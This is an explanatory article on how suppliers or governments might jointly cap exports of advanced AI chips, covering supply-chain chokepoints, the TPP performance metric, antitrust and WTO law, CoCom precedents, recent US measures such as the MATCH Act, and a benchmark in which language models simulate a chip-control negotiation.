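# Export quotas on advanced AI chips agreed among their suppliers

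## AI chips, their suppliers and the idea of an export quota

An export quota is a ceiling on the quantity of a product that sellers may send abroad in a given period. Oil exporters and coffee-growing countries have accepted such ceilings together, mostly to hold up the price. Some governments have reason to want quotas on advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, because they would like to limit how much computing power their rivals can buy. If only one supplier limits its exports, its customers can buy from another, but when all the suppliers do so together, customers must go without the withheld chips at least until a new supplier enters the market.

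No agreement among suppliers to set export quotas on advanced AI chips was publicly known as of December 2026. The main limits in force are ones the US government imposes on Nvidia and its competitors.

### From design to finished chip

An AI accelerator (AI chip) is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H200. Most of those on sale are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying matrices and vectors, and a GPU does many of these multiplications at once. Since 2017 Nvidia has also put tensor cores into its data-centre GPUs. These are small circuits that multiply whole matrices and add up the results.

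No company makes such a chip alone. Nvidia designs its chips with specialised software but owns no chip factory. It sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' plans. The leading American designers almost always use TSMC in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the research organisation's estimates of chip sales, Google draws up the general architecture of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), while the American chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC.

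The foundry prints circuits onto silicon with light. For the finest patterns it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. It is a substantial cost. Epoch AI puts the price at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the 141 gigabytes in an H200 cost roughly $1,400 to $2,800. The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into a single unit. Packaging has become more demanding as designs have grown. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200's, uses two pieces of silicon because a single piece was reaching the largest area that a lithography machine can print.

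*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this supply chain makes computing power easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. A chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, unlike data or a trained model, which anyone can copy. A few companies also dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

That concentration gives an agreement "among suppliers" two possible meanings. It could cover the companies that sell finished chips, or the companies and countries needed to make them. TSMC sells no AI chips of its own, but designers cannot export chips unless a foundry makes them. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, evidently needed TSMC. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that Huawei used other design firms to get its Ascend AI chips made there despite American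 controls.

### Measuring a chip

The number of chips is a poor unit for an export quota because newer chips are more powerful. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing performance of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a fixed number of the newest chips would provide twice as much computing power after about seventeen months.

United States export rules use total processing performance (TPP) instead:

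TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of two is there because each operation is a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

Nvidia gives the peak speed of its H100, the H200's predecessor, as about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length keeps designers from raising a chip's TPP just by switching to shorter numbers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which covers a recent rule, cites a roughly consistent calculation that 12 million TPP equals about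 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP each.

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP score because they have the same processor. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, a difference that TPP doesn't measure.

Market estimates mostly use the H100-equivalent, a simpler measure related to TPP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Both measures use published specifications, which can differ from real performance.

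### Who supplies the chips

The shipment figures below, for the last quarter of 2025, come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The shares other than Nvidia's were calculated from these figures.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share | Main route to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Sold to outside customers |
| Google | 976,000 | about 22% | Google's own data centres and cloud |
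| AMD | 226,000 | about 5% | Sold to outside customers |
| Amazon | 221,000 | about 5% | Amazon's own data centres and cloud |
| Huawei | 132,000 | about 3% | Sold to outside customers, mainly in China |

These estimates are less precise than they look. Epoch AI publishes similar figures as ranges, in which the high end is mostly about twice the low end, and it is least confident in its numbers for Amazon. The list also omits smaller designers.

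As the last column of the table shows, Nvidia and AMD sell chips on the open market, while Google and Amazon design theirs for their own data centres. Outsiders have mostly used Google's and Amazon's chips by renting computing time. Excluding those two companies raises Nvidia's share from two-thirds of the supply to about 89%. Which figure better measures Nvidia's importance to a quota depends on whether buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips can get access to Google's TPUs instead. That access has been changing, and Epoch AI expected Google to begin selling TPUs to outside customers, including the AI company Anthropic, in 2026.

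Most of this output goes to buyers whose access is not in dispute. Five American cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% early in 2024. Nvidia's special models for China made up around 15% of its sales during the periods when it could legally sell them. An export quota aimed at China would therefore put a modest fraction of Nvidia's revenue at stake, though still a large sum. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million units of one such model, the H20, in 2024 for more than $12 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI.

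A second-tier supplier has a small market share or less advanced products, but could sell chips to replace those the leading suppliers withhold. AMD is the largest candidate that already sells on the open market, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's technical lead without taking much of its market. Both are American, however, so a US government order that stops Nvidia can stop them too. Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival Cambricon are harder to restrain. An export quota would not cover their sales inside China even if they signed it, yet each of those sales can replace a chip that a foreign supplier held back. Google is hard to classify because it is a large chip designer but a new seller. Start-ups are also candidates, though Nvidia acquired one of them, Groq, in December 2025, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*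 (2026).

### What a quota can limit

A quota by supplier limits how much each company or country may ship. It does not restrict where the chips go, so a single buyer could in principle collect every supplier's allowance. A quota by destination limits how much a country may receive from all suppliers together, but it leaves the suppliers competing to fill the allowance, and those that ship early gain at the expense of those that wait. A quota by customer limits how much one company or data centre may have. It suits a government worried about single very large installations, but a customer can get around it by splitting into several companies or renting from a neighbour.

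The American rules include examples of the last two kinds. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave most countries an allocation of total computing power per company and per country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) mentions limited shipments of the H200 to China under licence, which is a restriction by destination.

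The 12 million TPP in the rule of November 2026 is a licensing threshold, though it resembles a quota by customer. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, Russia and some twenty other places access to more than that amount. BIS will decide the applications case by case, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, so it may permit much more than 12 million TPP.

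Each of the three kinds also needs a definition of "export". When Google sends TPUs to its own data centre in another country, for example, the chips cross a border without being sold.

### Cartels and security quotas

A producer cartel is a group of producers that jointly limits output or fixes prices, usually to raise profit. A security quota is meant to limit what buyers can do with the product, regardless of the effect on suppliers' profits. Although companies usually form cartels and governments usually set security quotas, governments can also restrict supply for revenue, as the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, do.

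A cartel can tolerate an outsider with a tenth of the market as long as the price stays high, but a security quota has to limit the total number of chips that reach the buyer. Suppose the members withhold 100,000 chips and outside suppliers replace 60,000 of them with chips of equal power. Leakage, the share of a cut in members' sales that outsiders replace, is then 60%, and the quota has achieved only 40% of the intended reduction, even if prices have doubled and every member is satisfied.

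A cartel's members gain as a group by restricting sales, although each would gain more by cheating, whereas a security quota may leave the whole group worse off. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At $30,000, each chip brings in $23,600 above its production cost. A supplier that cuts its sales by 20% earns the same profit as before only if the price of the remaining chips rises by about 20%, to $35,900. That may well happen where buyers are desperate for chips, and a security quota would then be profitable for suppliers, as a cartel is. If a country's quota is zero, suppliers have no sales left there on which to earn the higher price.

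This arithmetic assumes that the withheld chips go unsold. If memory or foundry capacity limits production and customers elsewhere are waiting, the supplier can sell the chips to them and lose little. A quota agreed during a shortage should therefore cost suppliers less than the same quota agreed during a glut.

US export policy mixes national security with commercial motives. In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service notes that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. A government that takes a share of each sale has a reason to want more sales, which conflicts with the job of enforcing a limit on them.

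### One government's order

The closest thing to an agreement among suppliers is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* also reports a joint list of technologies that need protection. Neither article mentions a limit on exports. Two of the three big memory makers are based in South Korea. Taiwan, home of TSMC, is not on the list of signatories, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, was among those expected to sign a week later.

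The United States and China did not settle anything between themselves either. Their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology. AI chips did not appear in China's official summary of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

American law takes the place of an agreement among suppliers, and it reaches well beyond American companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can claim authority over chips made abroad if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Other governments have sometimes negotiated with Washington and aligned their controls with its own, as Japan and the Netherlands did for chipmaking tools.

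Under an order of this kind, Nvidia and AMD don't need to trust each other, because the same office can bind both. The order gives much less assurance to a foreign government deciding whether to restrict its own suppliers, because the US can reverse it unilaterally. Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and approved them again in August. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

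## Choosing the signatories and the legal form

A US order limiting chip exports lasts only as long as the US government wants it to. A more durable limit would need other parties to commit to it as well. These could be the companies that design AI chips, their home governments, or the states whose industries control bottlenecks in chip production.

### Who would have to agree

| Signatories | How many must agree | What they give up | Who can block |
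|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Two (Nvidia and AMD) for nearly all open-market sales, three if Google sells TPUs widely | Sales to restricted buyers | Nvidia, or a competition authority |
| Designers' governments | One (the United States), or two with China | Export earnings and the freedom to change policy | Either government |
| Bottleneck states | One to five, depending on the bottleneck | Sales of tools, memory or foundry work | Any state whose companies can replace what the others withhold |

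By the estimates in the previous section, Nvidia and AMD together shipped about 96% of the computing power that designers sold to outside customers at the end of 2025. No agreement among designers could work without Nvidia. AMD matters mainly because, if it stayed out, it could take the customers Nvidia turned away under the quota. The sales at stake are large even under today's restrictions. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China in the three months to October 2026.

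Nvidia can also obstruct export limits set by a government. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before any went to China. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill.

The US government can by itself restrict four of the five largest designers, which shipped about 97% of the five companies' total. The fifth is Huawei, which is under Chinese jurisdiction, so the second signatory would have to be China. China would be unlikely to sign a quota on its own purchases. It might consider a mutual limit on what both countries' companies sell elsewhere, but then each government would hold a veto and would have to trust the other's figures.

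Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a chip agreement needs the active participation of only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Some limits need fewer participants. The Dutch government alone could keep a country from building factories for the most advanced AI chips, because making those chips requires EUV machines that only the Netherlands supplies. It could not stop Chinese factories from making less advanced AI chips with the older machines they already have.

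If several states make the same product, any state that stays out of the agreement can take the orders the others refuse. A limit on high-bandwidth memory would therefore need both South Korea and the United States to sign. A limit on foundry work would need those two and Taiwan, since TSMC's only major competitors are Samsung and Intel (O'Keefe 2024, *Chips for Peace*).

These states would also bear unequal costs. ASML has told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China, so signing a tool ban would be expensive for the Netherlands. A tool ban would also be slow, because it affects how many chips Chinese factories can make in later years, not how many H200s Nvidia ships this quarter.

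### Agreements between companies

If Nvidia and AMD agreed on how many chips each would export, they would be competitors agreeing to restrict output. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits such agreements. Courts treat them as illegal whether or not they did any harm, and executives who make them risk up to ten years in prison.

A good motive is no defence under the Sherman Act. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that the Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous. Courts would probably reject a national security defence from two chip companies for the same reason, unless the companies were acting under a government order.

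American law does make exceptions for exports:

- The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts associations that exist solely for export trade and register with the Federal Trade Commission.
- The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 lets the Commerce Department, with the Justice Department's agreement, issue certificates that protect exporters from criminal prosecution and triple damages.
- The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act, also of 1982, puts export conduct outside the Sherman Act unless it has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce or American exporters.

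Congress wrote these exceptions to help American companies sell more abroad, so they are poorly suited to an agreement to sell less. Chips that Nvidia and AMD held back from China would mostly go to other customers, many of them American, which would tend to lower prices at home. Yet the Webb-Pomerene Act denies protection to an association that intentionally raises *or depresses* American prices for the goods it exports. The association also may not restrain the exports of American competitors outside it, so it could not stop an American start-up from undercutting it. It could not include Huawei either. In 1949 a federal court in New York held that the act did not protect American alkali producers who had divided world markets with foreign ones.

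An American exemption also has no force abroad. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that limit production or markets, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The EU has no statute exempting export cartels, but the ban covers only agreements that affect competition inside the EU. It would therefore apply to a quota that included European customers, though perhaps not to one on sales to China alone. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1988, the EU's Court of Justice held that European competition law could apply to foreign producers who fixed prices on sales to Europe. Some of them belonged to a Webb-Pomerene association, but this did not exempt them, because American law allowed their cartel without requiring it.

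China's Anti-Monopoly Law likewise covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. A quota aimed at China would therefore expose its members to prosecution in the jurisdiction with the strongest motive to pursue it. *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply* (Lee, 2024) raises a similar problem for chip companies whose governments press them to coordinate. Even if those governments relax their own competition rules, governments outside the arrangement may still enforce theirs.

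The legal position changes when a state gives the order. In the leading American case, the International Association of Machinists, a trade union, sued OPEC and its member countries in 1978 for fixing the price of oil. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act shields governments from suits over their non-commercial activities, and a district court dismissed the case because it regarded a country's control over its own natural resources as governmental rather than commercial. In 1981 an appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, the act of state doctrine, under which American courts decline to judge the official acts of foreign governments on their own territory.

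The district court's reasoning applies only in part to chips, because they are not a natural resource and private companies make them. The appeals court's reasoning applies better, since granting or refusing an export licence is plainly an official act.

Private companies have no sovereign immunity, but they can argue that their government compelled them to act. Chinese makers of vitamin C did so after American buyers sued them in 2005 for fixing prices and restricting exports. The defence took sixteen years to succeed. The Supreme Court sent the case back to an appeals court, which ordered its dismissal in 2021 out of respect for the Chinese law that had required the coordination. A chip company would be much safer with a written order that sets its quota than with officials who encourage it to agree on one with its competitors.

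### Agreements between governments

If governments set the quotas together, they avoid most of competition law, but trade law applies. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the core treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), prohibits restrictions on exports to other members, explicitly including quotas and export licences. China lost a case under it in 2014 over its export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, and dropped the quotas the following year. The rule also covers informal restrictions. In 1988, a GATT panel ruled against the export monitoring Japan had adopted under its 1986 semiconductor agreement with the United States.

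Two other ways of limiting supply fit Article XI better. The first is an export tax, which would make chips more expensive abroad. The article exempts duties and taxes, but the US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. The second is a production quota. The article covers exports, not production, and lawyers often give this as the reason OPEC's output quotas may be lawful. However, a production quota on chips would also cut supplies to the signatories' own AI companies.

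A government that wants an export quota would have to rely on Article XXI, the security exception. This lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including during an emergency in international relations or when the action relates to trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that a panel may check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it, but it left the rest largely to the government.

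By that standard, a security quota on sales to a military rival has a fair chance, a quota that covers friendly countries has a poorer one, and a producer cartel has hardly any. Washington's 15% share of the proceeds from H20 sales would make such a case harder to argue, because a government that collects a fee on each chip has trouble claiming that the chips endanger it.

The WTO may never issue a final ruling on the argument. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, but the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can stall the case by appealing. Retaliation is a more immediate risk for the signatories than a legal defeat.

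### Proposals

Proposals for agreements on chips are vague about quantities. O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, proposes that states regulate their own most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply. The core members would be the United States and its democratic allies, which O'Keefe says contribute over 90% of the supply chain's value. He sets no ceiling on what a non-member may buy. Access depends on the buyer's status, as with enriched uranium, though he concedes that the comparison is imperfect because AI chips have far more harmless uses.

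Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes a little closer to a quota. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to countries without approved safeguards. Members would not export "(large quantities of)" state-of-the-art chips to states that fail to meet the safety standards of a new international AI agency. The brackets are his, and he doesn't say what a large quantity is. The phrase implies that small quantities would be allowed, so someone would have to set the limit.

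Belfield argues that members would stay because chips improve quickly. Older chips soon fall behind, so a state cannot leave the agreement and rely on a stockpile, but must keep buying from the members. This gives buyers a reason to comply but doesn't explain why sellers would forgo sales. For sellers, he relies on alliance politics and a shared fear of "compute havens", places whose lax rules would attract AI developers as tax havens attract money. He admits that states without chips may find the arrangement unfair, and that it could encourage smuggling and Chinese self-sufficiency.

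Only *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes quotas outright. It proposes two kinds, to create a "pause button" for dangerous AI training. For the first, a Chip Producers Alliance of governments would coordinate national production quotas, and each government would divide its quota among its manufacturers. The models for this are OPEC and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to projected legitimate need. For the second, an international council would classify buyers and determine how many chips each may receive, and national licensing offices would apply the limits.

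Of the two models Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, the drug agency has legal power over every manufacturer it regulates, while OPEC is a group of sovereign states that cannot force one another to comply. A Chip Producers Alliance would resemble OPEC among governments and the drug agency within each country. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no figures for either quota and no formula for dividing the total, and they don't explain what would keep a government from raising its own share.

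Lee, a professor of law at Seoul National University, writes about the Chip 4 Alliance, an American plan for cooperation with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He warns that if the four governments decide together who makes what and where it goes, the result could be an "OPEC-style cartel for the digital age" that stifles innovation. By his figures, the four account for 82% of the world chip market, with 84% of chip design and as much as 99% of memory. That would give them the market power for a quota, but he reports no plan to use it that way. They have less power over manufacturing equipment, where their share is 77% and excludes ASML.

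### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was roughly the kind of agreement that O'Keefe wants. The Western allies set it up without a treaty in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and it eventually had seventeen members. The members agreed on lists of goods by unanimous vote, and each government enforced them under its own law.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country could apply for an exception, which also required every member's consent. Any government could therefore hold up a competitor's sale. In practice, members approved most requests, and in the 1970s the United States, the strongest advocate of strict controls, made more requests than any other member.

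CoCom also limited quantities in its early years. Members embargoed the goods on one list and capped shipments of those on another. They dropped the second list in 1958, during a general relaxation of controls that European governments had sought for the sake of trade. The embargo on the most sensitive goods lasted until CoCom dissolved in 1994.

The unanimity rule stopped members from changing the lists without one another's consent, but it could not make them comply. CoCom had applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union since the Korean War. After failing to persuade the United States to end the difference, Britain announced in 1957 that it would no longer apply the extra controls on China, and most of the others followed. Companies also broke the rules on their own, as Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg did in the 1980s.

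The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, is looser. Its members agree on common lists, but none can veto another's sale. Every addition to the lists needs the consent of all members, including Russia, so Russia could block a quota under Wassenaar's rules, and any member could break one without the others' consent. Al Ramiah and colleagues use Wassenaar as the model for their buyer quotas, though they also argue that voluntary measures will not suffice for AI, which the history supports.

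### The 2023 understanding on tools

The closest modern case of suppliers restricting sales together concerns chipmaking tools. In October 2022 the United States alone stopped its companies from selling advanced tools to China. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this a gamble and estimates that China would have needed decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with help from Dutch or Japanese companies. Those companies had seen little point in competing with American ones in these products, but an American withdrawal from the Chinese market might have made it worthwhile.

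Washington restricted tool exports first, partly because Chinese factories were buying tools as fast as they could, and partly to show its allies that it would bear the same costs it was asking of them. The Netherlands and Japan joined in late January 2023. Sources told CSIS that the two countries had agreed not to sell substitutes for the withheld American tools and to restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines. Both terms cover types of equipment and set no numerical quota.

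Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because the governments had not settled every detail. The governments also did not publish the terms, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. Such secrecy makes it easier for governments to commit, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are complying, and a quota requires figures that the members can check.

The three countries still apply different rules. American toolmakers may not service their machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ASML can therefore help keep machines running in China that the Netherlands would no longer let it sell there. Still, the central bargain seems to have held, though conditions were favourable, since only three governments had to agree and the United States had already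 given up its own sales.

### Pax Silica and the MATCH Act

American policy has since moved towards both a broad coalition with few obligations and a law that would force allies to comply.

The coalition is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven signatories, made up of Sweden and the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration a year later. Taiwan and the Netherlands take part but have not signed, although the United States has repeatedly approached the Dutch.

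Its signatories have accepted no binding limit on chip exports. The Atlantic Council describes it as a project to build an economic order, in which members contribute capital, minerals or engineering talent and get help buying American AI products. A critique from the Center for European Policy Analysis calls the commitments vague and the criteria for joining unclear. It also points out that Washington was asking partners to coordinate their export controls while letting Nvidia sell H200s to China for a 25% fee. If the largest supplier grants itself exceptions, its partners have little reason to turn down sales of their own.

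The law is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that it would ban companies from exporting to any part of China the deep ultraviolet lithography machines that Chinese factories use in place of EUV. It would also restrict servicing and spare parts for machines that Chinese chipmakers named in the bill already use. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' equipment.

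The Dutch government objects. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said there that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites POLITICO. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in reporting rifts among the allies, but it quotes named officials speaking on the record.

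By early December the MATCH Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act had by then survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

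The MATCH Act treats the number of willing signatories as unimportant, because American technology in foreign tools gives Washington a claim to control them anyway. This may well work on ASML in the short run. But a quota depends on each member's customs officers and licensing staff to count shipments and report violations, and a government that joined under protest can do this work slowly. The act also gives toolmakers a reason to stop using American parts in their machines.

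### A simulated negotiation

No government has held public talks on a chip export quota, so there is no bargaining record to examine. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) offer a rough substitute in *GPS-BENCH*, a benchmark that tests how well language models predict the effects of policies. As a case study, they had models act out a negotiation over the American chip controls of October 2022, though the negotiation did not cover quotas.

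The simulation has thirteen actors, among them the US executive, China's government, Nvidia, TSMC, Taiwan and the EU. A language model plays each one using a file of its documented actions, aims and red lines. In one experiment, the actors spent ten rounds trying to persuade each other. They changed position once in 370 opportunities with DeepSeek-V3 and 13 times in 390 with Qwen2.5-72B.

In another experiment, each actor first named the step it would take alone and then proposed joint actions to chosen partners, who could accept, reject or make a counter-offer. Six rounds produced 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. The American side's plans included a chip factory in Arizona that would not supply China, while the Chinese side pooled money for self-sufficiency. In a second run, each actor had to include a rival, and 37 of 72 coalitions included both American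 and Chinese actors. Their deals included a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify and trade freely, but excluded the most advanced chips.

In their main text, Le and colleagues attribute the contrast to the instruction and say it did not emerge from the agents. In an appendix, they call the divide "a preference rather than an inability". The first, more cautious reading is better. A language model that must propose a deal with a rival will write one, which is little evidence of whether Beijing or Washington would sign it.

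The fact that neither model crossed the divide is also weak evidence. Both were trained on text up to about 2024, which probably covered how governments reacted to the 2022 controls, so they may have repeated those reactions. Their files came from public records, which leave out private diplomacy such as the talks behind the January 2023 understanding. The simulation also groups the parties too broadly to show who would sign. A single actor represents the toolmakers of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the simulation could not have produced the current dispute over the MATCH Act, in which the Dutch government is defending ASML.

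The simulated actors also lose no revenue when they join a coalition, and none has to decide a year later whether to ship a few thousand more chips than it promised.

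## Fixing the product, the unit and the total

Before suppliers can promise to keep to their shares, they have to agree on which chips count, how to measure them and how large the total should be. The only examples for AI chips are unilateral US government limits, set or drafted since January 2025, and none of these ceilings has yet reduced the number of chips a country received.

### The unit

Counting chips is simplest, because a customs officer can open a crate and check. The trouble is that chips improve. The doubling time of 1.43 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found means that the best chip becomes about 1.62 times as fast each year (2^(1/1.43)). Suppose a country may import 100,000 of the best chips every year:

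| Year | Chips allowed | Computing power, in first-year chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 162,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 264,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 428,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 695,000 |

Over five years the country buys 500,000 chips but gets as much computing power as about 1.65 million first-year chips would provide. In practice the increase comes in jumps, when a new generation goes on sale. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Nvidia's H200 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the B200 at about 4,500 trillion. A buyer who switched from the H200 to the B200 would get about 2.3 times the computing power from the same allowance.

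A ceiling in TPP avoids this. For example, a ceiling of 790 million TPP would allow about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. But TPP leaves out memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model. To produce each word of an answer, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, so fast memory can make up for a slower processor. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but moves data to and from memory faster. Under a TPP ceiling, a hundred H20s would count as about fifteen H100s, although they are far more useful than that for some work.

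Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, has the opposite fault as a unit because it ignores processor speed. Signatories could set one ceiling for TPP and another for bandwidth, and a buyer would have to stop buying when it reached either one. American rules use bandwidth only to decide which chips are eligible for export.

An agreement could also cap the dollar value of sales, which exporters already declare to customs, but prices vary too much for such a cap to reliably limit the number of chips. IFP reports that some customers could get H200s for $17,000 to $19,000, while Chinese buyers were offered them at about $27,000 and online sellers asked up to $34,000. A cap of $2.4 billion would allow 133,000 chips at $18,000 but only 71,000 at $34,000. Sellers could fit more chips under the cap by declaring low prices. If the shortage pushed prices up instead,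 the cap would allow fewer chips than intended.

TPP is probably the best main unit if the agreement covers enough products. A limit on the H200 alone would leave out weaker chips that buyers can get in bulk. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with American export rules. The cards' list prices totaled over $35 billion. A ceiling on the total TPP of all chips would count these cards.

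### Fixed and moving ceilings

A fixed TPP ceiling becomes relatively stricter as computing power grows elsewhere. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that American computing power has historically grown about threefold a year. If a ceiling held a country's computing power at a tenth of America's current level, the country would have about 1% as much as America after two years of such growth. That would suit a government that wants to hold back a rival, but it would give a friendly country good reason to look for another supplier.

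The ceiling can instead rise as the buyer's own chips improve. In 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House select committee on China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which American companies could sell China only chips slightly better than those it can make in volume. The reasoning is that a supplier that refuses to sell a chip loses revenue but denies the buyer little if the buyer can make an equivalent at home.

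CNAS's conversions imply that the H200 has about a third more TPP than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so whether China could buy it would depend on how large a margin "slightly" allows. If Huawei mass-produced its planned 910D, and that chip matched the H100 as CNAS assumes, China could buy the H200 even if no margin were allowed.

Signatories could apply the same principle to quantities, for instance by letting China import as much computing power as it produces, but they would need to know how much that is. CNAS cites two forecasts for 2026. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expected 300,000 of the 910C, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of the 910D. These are equivalent to roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200s, so using the higher forecast would more than double the ceiling, which would benefit Nvidia.

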